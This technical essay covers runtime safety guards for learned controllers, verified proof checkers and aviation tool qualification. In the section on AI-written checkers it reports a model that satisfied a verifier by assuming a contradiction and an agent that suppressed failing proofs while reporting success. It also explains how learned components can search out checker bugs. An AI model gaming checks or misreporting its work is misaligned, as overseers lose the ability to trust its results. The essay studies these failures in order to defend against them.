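Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the design. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to get the features of the first with the safety of the second. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, starts with a sorting example in which engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. The fast program may move items but not add, delete or change them, and a checker tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program gets the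 order wrong or exceeds its time limit, the slow one sorts the list.

In Sha's design, the system rejects any control command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without testing whether they are correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and optimised for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

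Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so the controller tries dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. Researchers in this field call the guard a shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual ways to build one. A program can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state, but it often has to divide variables such as speed and distance into cells, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. It can instead analyse each action while the system runs, but this mostly guarantees safety for only a limited time ahead. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer took a third approach in 2018, in which an expert proves a general formula for the safe actions and the shield only evaluates it.

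### The condition that the guard keeps true

Call a state recoverable if the backup controller can bring the system to safety from there without an accident on the way. The guard lets the network's action through only if two conditions hold for every way the system might respond:

1. The system stays out of unsafe states until the next check.
2. At the next check, it is in a recoverable state.

If the network's action fails the guard's test, the backup controller acts for that cycle. A system that starts in a recoverable state will therefore be in a recoverable state at every later check, because the guard allows only network actions that pass this test and the backup's actions keep the system on its way to safety. The argument does not depend on any property of the network.

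Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and has a guard that checks it every 0.1 seconds. At speed v, braking rate b and cycle length T, the guard allows an acceleration a if the free distance d satisfies

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop.

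| Action for 0.1 s | Distance covered (m) | New speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Total needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 | 20.2 | 40.804 | 42.814 |
| Hold speed | 2 | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.975 | 19.5 | 38.025 | 40 |

With 42.5 metres free, the guard lets the network hold the car's speed but not increase it. With 41 metres free, the car has to slow down, though braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough for now. If it held its speed for one more cycle, it would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s even with full braking afterwards.

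If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the true distance may be 1 metre less than the reading, so the guard allows acceleration only at a reading of at least 43.814 metres. This extra margin stays at 1 metre from cycle to cycle because every check uses a new reading. After an acceleration that was only just allowed, the car has 40.804 metres left, exactly its stopping distance, but the sensor may show 39.804. The guard should then apply full brakes, which are still sufficient. An error of 0.5 m/s in the speed requires a larger margin, about 2.1 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

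### Control envelopes

A control envelope is a rule that gives all the permitted actions in each state and leaves the choice between them open. Feng and colleagues' simplest example is a train that must stop before a point e. It may always brake, and it may accelerate if it satisfies the same inequality as the car. Differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, expresses the safety claim as

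Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Here Ctrl is the envelope, Plant describes the train's motion for up to T seconds, and the star means any number of repetitions. The formula means that if a train starts in a state satisfying Init, it is safe after any number of cycles. To prove this, an expert finds a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every cycle, then has the theorem prover KeYmaera X check the steps. For the train, the condition is that its position plus its stopping distance is at most e, which is the definition of a recoverable state.

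The guarantee has no time limit. Tools that compute the behavior of a network and its environment step by step accumulate approximation errors. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that in practice their guarantees cover seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

The ModelPlex method turns a proved envelope into a formula that tests a single state and action with ordinary arithmetic. A guard can evaluate this formula in every cycle. Engineers can also give the formula to a network verifier as a specification and prove in advance that the network never leaves the envelope. Either way, the envelope comes from known physics, so nobody has to train and verify a neural barrier certificate.

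A safety proof for an envelope can be valid without showing that the real system is safe. Suppose the envelope permits a car only to hold its speed, and only if the car will stay clear of the obstacle until the next check. At 20 m/s and 1 metre from the obstacle, the envelope permits no action. In the logic, the run ends there, so no run contains a collision and the theorem holds, but the real car keeps moving. The designer therefore also has to prove that every reachable state has a permitted action.

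### Envelopes that small errors break

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, strengthen this requirement. In every reachable state, some permitted action must remain safe even with the worst error in sensing, computation or execution. They describe this as a game between a player who picks the action and an opponent who picks the error.

In the introductory example, a robot moves along a corridor towards a wall. At a distance p from the wall, it may choose any forward speed v for which it covers at most p before the next decision. In real arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But when it is right next to the wall, even the smallest forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because the same error can push the robot a little closer in every cycle and it cannot move back. Allowing the robot to reverse solves this problem.

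Their controller for this robot sets the speed to

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10 the speed at the wall is 0, which leaves no margin. With M = 9.5 the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. It still backs away at about 0.006 if the sensor reads 0.25 too far and the speed is also wrong by 0.25. Teuber and colleagues proved the controller safe with both errors at every distance from 0 to 100. Tolerating these errors also allows faster hardware. A 32-bit fixed-point version was accurate to about 5 millionths and took 68 clock cycles, while a version with at most 17 bits stayed within the permitted error of 0.25 and took 30 clock cycles.

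An earlier envelope for cruise control, proved safe in real arithmetic, had the same weakness. It let a car get so close to the one in front that only braking at exactly the maximum rate would prevent a crash. The guard in the braking example has this flaw too. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 41.64 metres to stop from 20.2 m/s but may have only 40.804. A robust guard uses a braking rate that the car can always reach.

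Teuber and colleagues revised the cruise-control envelope and proved the new one safe and robust. They then verified a network with 256 ReLUs against it, allowing an error of up to 1 in the commanded acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no error was allowed. Generating fixed-point code that stayed within the allowed error took another hour and a half. A second network chose between full braking, steady speed and full acceleration. Near the border between two choices, even a tiny rounding error can change the network's choice, so the proof has to show that both are safe there. The proof succeeded for errors of up to 0.01 in the network's outputs.

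### Aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car usually can. Collision avoidance systems detect flight paths that might lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then advise the pilot to climb, descend or avoid one of the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing a new family of such systems, ACAS X. Researchers have trained neural networks for the vertical version, one for each advisory that may already be in force.

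Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked eight of these networks, with 270 ReLUs each, against a proved envelope from earlier research. They assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level and is 6 to 40 seconds away.

| Advisory in force | Result | Regions with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0 |
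| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 |

The regions differ in size, so their number does not measure how often a network would give unsafe advice. The two proofs took about 20 minutes each, and listing all the unsafe regions took between 3.66 and 5.45 hours per network. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even in the two networks in the first rows.

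In one counterexample, an aircraft was under instructions to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network switched the instruction to a descent at that rate, and a near collision followed 6 seconds later. A simple calculation shows why a reversal is dangerous. Suppose the aircraft is at the intruder's altitude 6 seconds before they pass, climbing at 25 feet per second, and can change its vertical speed by 8 feet per second every second. If it keeps climbing, it passes 150 feet above the intruder. If it reverses, it takes about three seconds to stop climbing, then descends for the rest of the time and passes only 6 feet above.

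A guard that checks once a second would not stop this reversal immediately. If the aircraft resumed climbing after one second, it would still pass 142 feet above the intruder, and after two seconds, 118 feet. After three seconds the separation would be only 78 feet, so the guard orders a climb at two seconds. Under these assumptions the aircraft avoids a near collision, but the pilot receives two opposite instructions within two seconds and has to follow each immediately. A usable guard needs a model that includes the pilot's reaction time, and probably a rule against repeated reversals. Either would make it reject the first reversal.

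The exhaustive lists help in designing such a guard because they give the conditions in which it must replace the network's advice. The replacement must be another advisory from the envelope. In level flight, the two proved networks could run without a guard as long as something confirms that the intruder is flying level.

Those two networks also passed the later test with bounded errors. Teuber and colleagues verified them in 27 and 19 minutes. The fixed-point versions needed 42-bit numbers to stay within the allowance, compared with 32 bits for cruise control. Each decision takes about 650 clock cycles, so the network itself is unlikely to miss a deadline.

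### Late checks and hopeless states

The proof for the car assumes a check every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the guard allows acceleration with exactly 42.814 metres free and the next check comes after 0.3 seconds. By then the car has reached 20.6 m/s with 36.7 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s despite full braking. A guard designed for 0.3-second cycles would have required 48.5 metres.

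T therefore has to be the longest possible interval, including the time to read the sensors, run the guard and move the brakes. The guard takes little of this time if it only evaluates a formula. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the shield added at most 15% to the training time. Sha lists three properties to verify: timeliness, that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the guard or the backup, and that the backup works despite those faults. A network that shares a processor with the guard could violate the first two by filling the memory or using up the computing time.

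A separate timer can cover the case where the guard itself hangs. For the car, the timer applies the brakes unless a newly approved command arrives in time. For an aircraft, no single command is safe in every situation, but each successful check establishes that a recovery manoeuvre exists. The guard can store that manoeuvre, and the timer can start it if the next check result does not arrive in time.

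No guard can keep the system safe once it is outside the recoverable states. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the car, the car still hits them at 10 m/s under full braking. The safety theorem does not apply because its starting condition is false, so the designer has to decide separately what the car should do. Braking is an obvious choice because it reduces the impact speed. To keep the theorem applicable, the guard would have to limit the car's speed wherever somebody might step out, which requires a model of pedestrians as well as brakes.

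### Wrong physical models

On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s². The guard, which assumes 5 m/s², still allows the car to accelerate with 42.814 metres free, although the car now needs 53.015 metres. The car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the arithmetic in both the guard and the proof is correct.

The cruise-control proofs assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, which real drivers often do not. Mitsch recommends monitors that also compare the surroundings with the model. This works well for gradual changes such as worn brakes, which the monitor can detect during an ordinary stop. It is less useful for the wet road, because the monitor can detect weak braking only once the car brakes, and by then the car may be 10 metres too close.

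Designers can instead build the worst case into the model. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer an airship in simulated wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. Ordinary tests had not revealed this.

### Guards that are too cautious

A guard that is always set for wet roads makes the car safer, but it stops the network from accelerating whenever less than 53 metres are free, even in dry weather. If the guard overrides most of the network's commands, the system behaves like its backup controller and the network is of little use.

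Feng and colleagues reduce this caution with a shield that learns from measurements. The proof holds for any valid lower bound on the unknown braking rate, so the shield can raise the bound while the system runs without a new proof. Suppose the car's brakes have a fixed but unknown strength, and 100 measurements average 5.06 m/s², with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.5. The average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the chance that it is too high by more than 0.26, or 5.2 standard deviations, is about one in ten million. If this risk is accepted, the shield can assume a braking rate of at least 4.8 m/s² and allow acceleration from 44.5 metres instead of 53.

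Each such estimate uses part of a fixed risk budget. Feng and colleagues prove that with a total budget of ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the physical model is right. A learned policy decides which measurements to combine and when to use the budget. It cannot see the measured values beforehand or reuse a measurement in a later estimate, because otherwise it could select measurements that happened to be favorable. Their model for trains allows the slope of the track to change only at a limited rate. If a dry road suddenly became wet, the bound of 4.8 would be wrong and the probability guarantee would no longer hold.

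They compared three versions of each learned controller in simulation. The return measures how well the controller did its task after training.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, learning shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
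| Train, smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No controller with a shield crashed, during or after training. After training, the collision-avoidance controller without a shield still crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 steps. The fixed shield kept the robot out of the river but also prevented it from learning to cross the bridge. The learning shield let it approach the bank, switch on its lamp and search for the bridge.

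In the aircraft task, the intruder may or may not follow the collision-avoidance rules. The fixed shield must always allow for an intruder that makes things worse, so it requires drastic manoeuvres. The learning shield observes the intruder and permits a gentler manoeuvre once it has established that the intruder complies. This raised the return almost to that of the controller without a shield.

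With a budget of one in ten million per encounter, the theorem would guarantee only that the chance of any collision over a million encounters is at most 10%. The actual risk may be far lower, but an airline would probably want a smaller budget, and the shield would then need more measurements before its restrictions could be loosened. Of the 32 statements that had to be proved for the case studies, KeYmaera X proved 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

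Training can also reduce the number of interventions. Mitsch suggests including each action's safety margin in the network's reward, so that the network learns to stay inside the envelope. The guard remains in place in case it does not.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing aviation standards do not work for learned components because they expect engineers to derive software from requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. A guard suits these standards better, since engineers can write requirements for it and test its code against them. Sha gives a precedent that involves no learning, in which an autopilot must meet Level A, the strictest software level, but takes its commands from a flight guidance system too complex to meet any level above C.

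ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this kind of design for aircraft under the name run-time assurance. A monitor watches a complex function and switches to a recovery function when necessary. The current text dates from 2021, as far as is publicly known. The standard is voluntary, so an aviation authority still has to accept it as evidence for a particular aircraft.

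In Europe, the AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to aviation-specific legislation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, so the detailed requirements will come from EASA. The agency's first AI proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

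EASA's 2023 roadmap defines Level 3 systems as those that operate with little or no human intervention. The technical guidance for them is still a draft concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. EASA has not yet proposed rules for Level 3. A network that advises a pilot about collisions would probably be Level 1, while one that flies an unmanned aircraft under a guard would probably be Level 3. In its September conference paper, EASA asks how operators will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment but does not mention run-time assurance.

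SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee, formed in 2019, published a list of gaps in the existing standards in 2021. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of documents gives 31 December 2026. A manufacturer planning an approval now should check whether the final text is out before relying on the draft.

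## What must be trusted in the checker itself

The guard for a car, the gap test for a power grid and the checker for Marabou's proof trees all let engineers trust a smaller program instead of a network. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, ask why anyone should trust a proof checker if they don't trust the solver that wrote the proof. They answer that checkers are much easier to write than solvers, so people can audit the code carefully, and that researchers have proved the algorithms of some checkers correct. Both answers concern the rules the checker applies, but a wrong verdict can also come from the code around those rules or from the machine that runs it.

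### The layers beneath a verdict

When a checker reads a SAT problem and an LRAT proof and prints "verified", we can be certain that the problem has no solution only if every layer in this table works. The faults listed there come from Philipp's study.

| Layer | Task | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define what acceptance means | A published standard for solver input defines one operation with a misplaced parenthesis |
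| Parser | Turn the file into a formula | The checker drat-trim reads −010 as −8 |
| Checking rules | Test each step of the proof | The checker lrat-check accepts a last step that follows from nothing |
| Verdict code | Print the result | An altered checker printed "verified" for every rejected proof |
| Compiler | Turn the source code into machine code | None reported |
| Hardware | Run the machine code | None reported |

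A formula with only two clauses can trigger the drat-trim fault. One clause makes variable 8 true and the other makes variable 10 false, and both can hold at once. But if the file writes the second variable as 010, drat-trim follows an old programming convention and reads the leading zero as marking a base-8 number, so 010 becomes 8. The clauses then require variable 8 to be both true and false, and drat-trim accepts a one-line refutation.

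The fault in lrat-check is in its checking rules. The last step of an LRAT refutation adds the empty clause, and its hints have to lead to a violated clause. lrat-check accepts an empty clause even if its hints don't lead to a violated clause, or if it has no hints. It therefore accepts a proof that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although making y true satisfies both. This fault had come back after an earlier repair. A third checker, lrat-trim, can treat the clause "x or not x", which is always true, as if it forced x to be true.

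### From readable code to verified machine code

In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) sets two conditions for relying on a proof checker. It should be much simpler than the tool it checks, and it should come with strong guarantees that its code is correct. A short program that someone has read carefully meets only the first. Marabou's original C++ checker also met only the first, so researchers wrote another in Imandra.

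When developers verify a checker in a proof assistant, the proof covers functions written in the assistant's own language. To get a program they can run, developers usually have an unverified tool translate these functions into a programming language. They then add unverified code for reading files and printing results, and compile everything with an unverified compiler. Tan and colleagues consider a bug in any of these steps unlikely but possible.

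CakeML is a programming language designed to close these gaps. Its developers defined it inside the proof assistant HOL4 and proved its compiler correct there. Some checkers use CakeML but still have unverified parts. The checker in *Dandelion* (2022), for approximations of mathematical functions, works with exact fractions, which grew so large inside HOL4 that a single multiplication could take six hours. *Dandelion* instead uses CakeML to produce verified machine code for the checker, but an unverified parser supplies its input. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a checker for rounding-error bounds with a version in each proof assistant. Both versions yield a program, but only the one from HOL4 is verified.

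For SAT, Tan and colleagues built cake_lpr, which checks LRAT proofs and proofs in a more powerful format. Their theorem covers the machine code, including the code that reads files and prints the verdict. Tan, Heule and Myreen, in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, summarise it roughly as follows:

If cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the first file named in the command parses to a formula that has no solution.

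The theorem also guarantees that the program never crashes, though it may run out of memory. The theorem assumes that the processor and operating system behave as CakeML models them.

The guarantee depends on what "parses" means. Tan and colleagues proved that when cake_lpr's printer writes out a well-formed formula, the parser reads back the same formula. This rules out many mistakes, but if the printer always writes ten as 10, a parser could meet this condition and still misread 010. Someone therefore has to compare the parser's definition with the official file format.

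The table compares three LRAT checkers. The times are for checking a proof, about 9.5 million steps long, that dominoes cannot cover a 100-by-100 chessboard with two opposite corners missing.

| | lrat-check | coq-lrat | cake_lpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Checking rules | trusted | proved | proved |
| Reading files, printing the verdict | trusted | trusted | proved |
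| Code generator and compiler | trusted | trusted | proved |
| Operating system and hardware | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Time | 9.3 s | over 10,000 s | 44.2 s |

The trusted base of coq-lrat and cake_lpr also includes the proof assistant's kernel. The extra 35 seconds that cake_lpr takes matter little for a check that runs once before deployment. For proofs in the more powerful format, cake_lpr was about ten times slower than an unverified program.

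Several machines can share the work on a very large proof. Each run of cake_lpr prints the range of steps it has checked and a fingerprint of the files. A final run confirms that the fingerprints match and that the ranges leave no gaps. For example, the ranges 0–2, 4–8, 2–4 and 8–12 cover 0 to 12. Tan and colleagues also proved this procedure correct, provided every line passed to the final run came from a real run of the checker.

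### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp had AI agents, almost all running on Claude Opus 5.5, write every line of code and proof. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but read none of the generated code or proofs.

For most certificate formats, the agents produced two checkers based on one Isabelle specification. Isabelle's code generator produces the slower checker directly from the formal theory. Other agents wrote the faster checker in Rust, with different data structures and proofs. The program verifier Verus checks the Rust code against a line-by-line copy of the specification.

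The checkers cover SAT solvers, SMT solvers and answer-set solvers. SMT solvers such as z3 handle formulas that also involve numbers and other data. In answer-set programming, the user writes rules, and the solver looks for a set of facts in which the rules support every fact without circularity. If the only rules derive A from B and B from A, neither is supported. Researchers have used answer-set solvers to search for attacks on security protocols. If no answer set exists, there is no attack within the limits of the search.

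Using Verus to verify the checkers is circular. Verus accepts a program if z3 finds no counterexample, but the checkers are meant to remove the need to trust z3. The agents therefore extended z3 to write certificates for its answers. Verifying the 20 software packages relied on 3,726 answers, of which 3,533 came from verifying the three Rust checkers themselves. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of these answers, and a separate Isabelle checker accepted the other 16, which involve fixed-length binary numbers. A faulty Rust checker could in principle approve the evidence for its own correctness, but the Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus or z3, so one of them would also have to be wrong for the error to go unnoticed.

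The other 17 packages are small examples from the same project. The perfect score shows that the certificates cover the code they were designed for, but it is weak evidence that they would cover arbitrary programs.

For answer sets, the agents ran the solver clingo 16,015 times with 100 different combinations of options. In 322 runs the solver wrote no proof because the format did not support the options, and another 31 runs produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the remaining 15,662 runs.

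Verus took 1,405 seconds to verify the 20 packages, and the additional checks took 1,345 seconds on the same laptop. The ratio varied widely between packages; the answer-set checker, for example, needed 75 seconds of verification and 545 seconds of checks. Writing proofs made clingo about 16% slower. The Rust checker for LRAT ran about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on 29 proofs, but it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler.

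The study also found faults in five solvers. In one case, z3 had to find a set B that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3} and has four elements when combined with itself. It reported that no such set exists, but {0, 1, 2, 3} is one. Clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported a plan as optimal when a better one existed. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored the command that withdraws an assumption. When the user asserted x = 1, withdrew it and then asserted x = 2, Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. The verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because x = 1 and x = 2 do contradict each other. Only a checker that reads the original problem can catch this error.

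### Errors that the agents' own tests missed

A certificate for a z3 answer shows that a formula has no solution, but not that Verus translated the original claim into that formula correctly. The agents therefore wrote a validator, which repeats the last step of Verus's translation and compares the results. Four of six independent reviews found errors in the validator's specification, though the validator had reported full success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a file with an unusual name that two parsers split up differently, and the system reported a false claim as both validated and certified.

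The parser for fixed-length binary and floating-point numbers has no second implementation. When a reviewer introduced 18 small errors into it, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the 15 could have led to false certificates. One made the parser read "round toward zero" as "round to nearest", which would matter for any claim about a floating-point network. The agents needed 101 new tests to catch all 18 errors.

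At first, the proofs did not cover the code that prints the verdict. Verus accepted six versions with deliberate errors in this code, including one that printed "verified" whenever it should have rejected. The agents then changed the function that prints "verified" so that Verus accepts a call to it only with a proof that the claim is true. Verus now rejects all six versions.

In each case, the agent that wrote the code had passing checks, and a more independent test exposed the error. Philipp cannot tell whether the agents made honest mistakes or took shortcuts to get a passing result, and a single project does not show how often such errors occur. Philipp also planted faults throughout the system. The verified checkers stopped every false proof, but several tools that enforce the development process needed repairs.

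### What remains in the trusted base

The agents wrote about 139,000 lines of code in Isabelle, Rust and Standard ML, the language of the Isabelle-based checkers. About a tenth of it is still trusted.

| Trusted code | Lines for SAT | Lines in total |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle specifications | 26 | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 276 | 2,538 |
| Parsers and other code for the Isabelle checkers | 324 | 5,649 |
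| Parsers for the Rust checkers | none (verified) | 1,659 |
| Input and output code for the Rust checkers | 434 | 1,150 |

For SAT, the specification is 26 lines long, and the trusted code around it is 40 times as long. Someone who reads only the specification, which defines a valid proof, therefore misses most of the places where an error could occur.

The trusted base also includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compilers, and the part of Verus that translates Rust code for z3. Philipp knows of three faults in that part. Each lets Verus accept a false claim even when z3's result is correct, so checking a certificate for that result does not catch the error. An Isabelle checker also accepted every certificate for the 20 packages, so those results don't depend on Verus alone.

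Answer-set certificates also leave out grounding, the step before the search in which a program called a grounder replaces general rules with concrete ones. For example, it might turn a rule about every computer in a network into one rule per computer. If it omitted one computer, the solver could correctly prove that the remaining rules allow no attack, even if the original rules allowed one.

No human has read the parsers. Philipp considers this acceptable only because each parser has a second implementation or systematic tests, and because the project lists the parser as trusted. For a medical device or an aircraft, a few thousand lines of parser code seem worth human review as well.

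### Search pressure on small checkers

A small checker has less code that could contain a bug, and one person can read all of it. Years of correct verdicts are limited evidence that it is correct, because ordinary solvers produce a narrow range of certificates. They would not normally write 10 as 010 or end a proof with a step that lacks hints, so years of use may never test those cases.

A proposer that searches for answers the checker will accept is more likely to find a fault in the checker than a solver that makes random mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts one in a billion false certificates. If a solver makes 1,000 random mistakes over its lifetime, the chance that the checker accepts any of them is about one in a million. If a learned component submits a billion random false certificates, the chance is about 63%. A directed search needs far fewer attempts. For example, a program that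 tried the shortest proofs first would find the lrat-check fault almost immediately.

The strength of this pressure depends on how the network is trained. A pump network trained to imitate doctors' past decisions puts almost no pressure on the checker. The power-grid networks put more pressure on it, because their training reduces the same gap that the checker later tests. If the formula for the gap contained an error, training could exploit it, as the search for prime-gap functions exploited a mistake in its scoring program.

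Philipp cites two cases involving language models. A model in training learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting a command that assumes a contradiction, from which any claim can be proved. In an industrial project, an agent used an assumption to suppress failing proofs and still reported success. Both used a documented feature of the verifier, and a simple filter can catch such uses. The cases are good evidence that a proposer will search for an easy way to pass, but weaker evidence that it will find a rare bug in a checker's code.

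### Proofs, second checkers and strict formats

A proof of soundness is the strongest defense against a search for false certificates that the checker accepts, because it covers every possible certificate. If the proof is correct, the search can succeed only by exploiting a layer that the proof leaves out, such as a parser that splits a name in the wrong place.

A second checker can catch errors in those layers, but two checkers' errors are seldom unrelated. If each checker accepted one false certificate in a billion and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a billion billion. If the second checker accepts 1% of the false certificates that the first accepts, it reduces the risk only a hundredfold.

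Philipp's two LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 cases in one test campaign, including about 3,200 that they had to reject. The campaign also revealed six differences between their parsers. The checkers use different compilers, so a single compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. They are less independent in other ways, because nearly all the agents used the same language model and those that wrote the Rust checkers had read the Isabelle theories. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one checker in each pair.

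Two checkers built from the same specification cannot catch an error in it. If the pump specification fails to rule out negative rates, any number of correct checkers will accept them. The second checker protects against mistakes in implementing the specification. To find mistakes in the specification, another person could write a second specification from the doctors' requirements, without seeing the first, and then compare the two.

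A checker with a strict input format rejects anything unusual instead of interpreting it. For example, it could reject every number with a leading zero. Philipp's SMT parsers accept only the part of the input language that Verus uses, and the floating-point checker accepts only rounding to nearest. The SMT certificate format also omits a kind of proof step that is valid for SAT but can lead to false conclusions when numbers are involved. As a result of this strictness, the checker rejects some correct certificates.

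Strict formats take little effort and seem worthwhile for any checker. If the checking rules already have a machine-checked proof, a second checker helps most when different people wrote its parser and it is built with a different compiler. If the learned component trains on a checker's verdicts, the developers could keep the second checker out of training and use it only for the final decision, so that the component could not adapt to bugs specific to that checker.

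### Qualified tools in aviation

Aviation authorities have rules for the tools engineers use to write and test aircraft software. The main software standard, DO-178C, assigns each tool a qualification level based on what a mistake in the tool could do and how critical the software is. The levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Possible effect of a tool error | Software level A | B | C | D |
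|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, and the result justifies omitting or reducing another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The companion standard DO-330 describes the work required at each level. The FAA accepts this approach to tool qualification in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). EASA's counterpart, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the FAA document as far as practicable.

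According to *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a program that generates Level A source code would normally need TQL-1 qualification, but it needs none if a qualified tool verifies the code. TQL-5 is enough for the checking tool because it can miss an error but not add one. This holds only if engineers do not use the result to omit or reduce other steps.

The two tools must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. Separate teams can develop them, or the checking tool can use a different technical method. According to Pothon, they cannot share libraries, and even writing both in the same programming language may be a problem because they would then depend on the same compiler.

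The approach has worked well for generated configuration data, where engineers can completely specify the correct content. For source code generated from a design, they still need manual reviews and separate analyses of running time, memory use and floating-point arithmetic. They must also run all the usual tests, some of which a fully qualified generator could make unnecessary. Pothon presents this as a personal view because an expert forum could not agree how to treat such pairs of tools.

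Proof checkers fit this scheme well. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues studied Kind 2, a tool that tries to prove properties of a system's design. In one case study, they prepared the documents for qualifying Kind 2. In the other, Kind 2 produced proof certificates for a qualified proof checker, so that Kind 2 itself would not need qualification. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the Kind 2 work as a simulated qualification and notes that such tools had rarely gone through a real one.

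These rules apply to tools used on the ground, which would include the Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs. A checker that runs during flight is aircraft software and needs its own software level.

The checking tool needs only the lowest qualification level, even though so much depends on it. That level is reasonable if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. But a learned generator that trains on the checker's verdicts can find the checker's mistakes, even if separate teams built the two programs. A manufacturer with such a generator should probably qualify the checker to a higher level than the table requires.

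## Properties that no exact checker can decide

Even if a checker has no faults anywhere from its parser to its processor, it tests only the property that someone wrote down. The argument for leaving authority with the checker also depends on that property being the one required for safety.

### Twenty-four correct checks and an overdose

The combined rate of the two infusion pumps must stay below 0.8 millilitres an hour. Every hour the network proposes 0.35 for one pump and 0.4 for the other. The checker computes 7/20 + 2/5 = 3/4 and accepts because this is less than 4/5. All 24 acceptances are correct, and the patient receives 18 millilitres over the day. If the body clears this drug slowly and the safe limit is 12 millilitres a day, the patient passes that limit after 16 hours.

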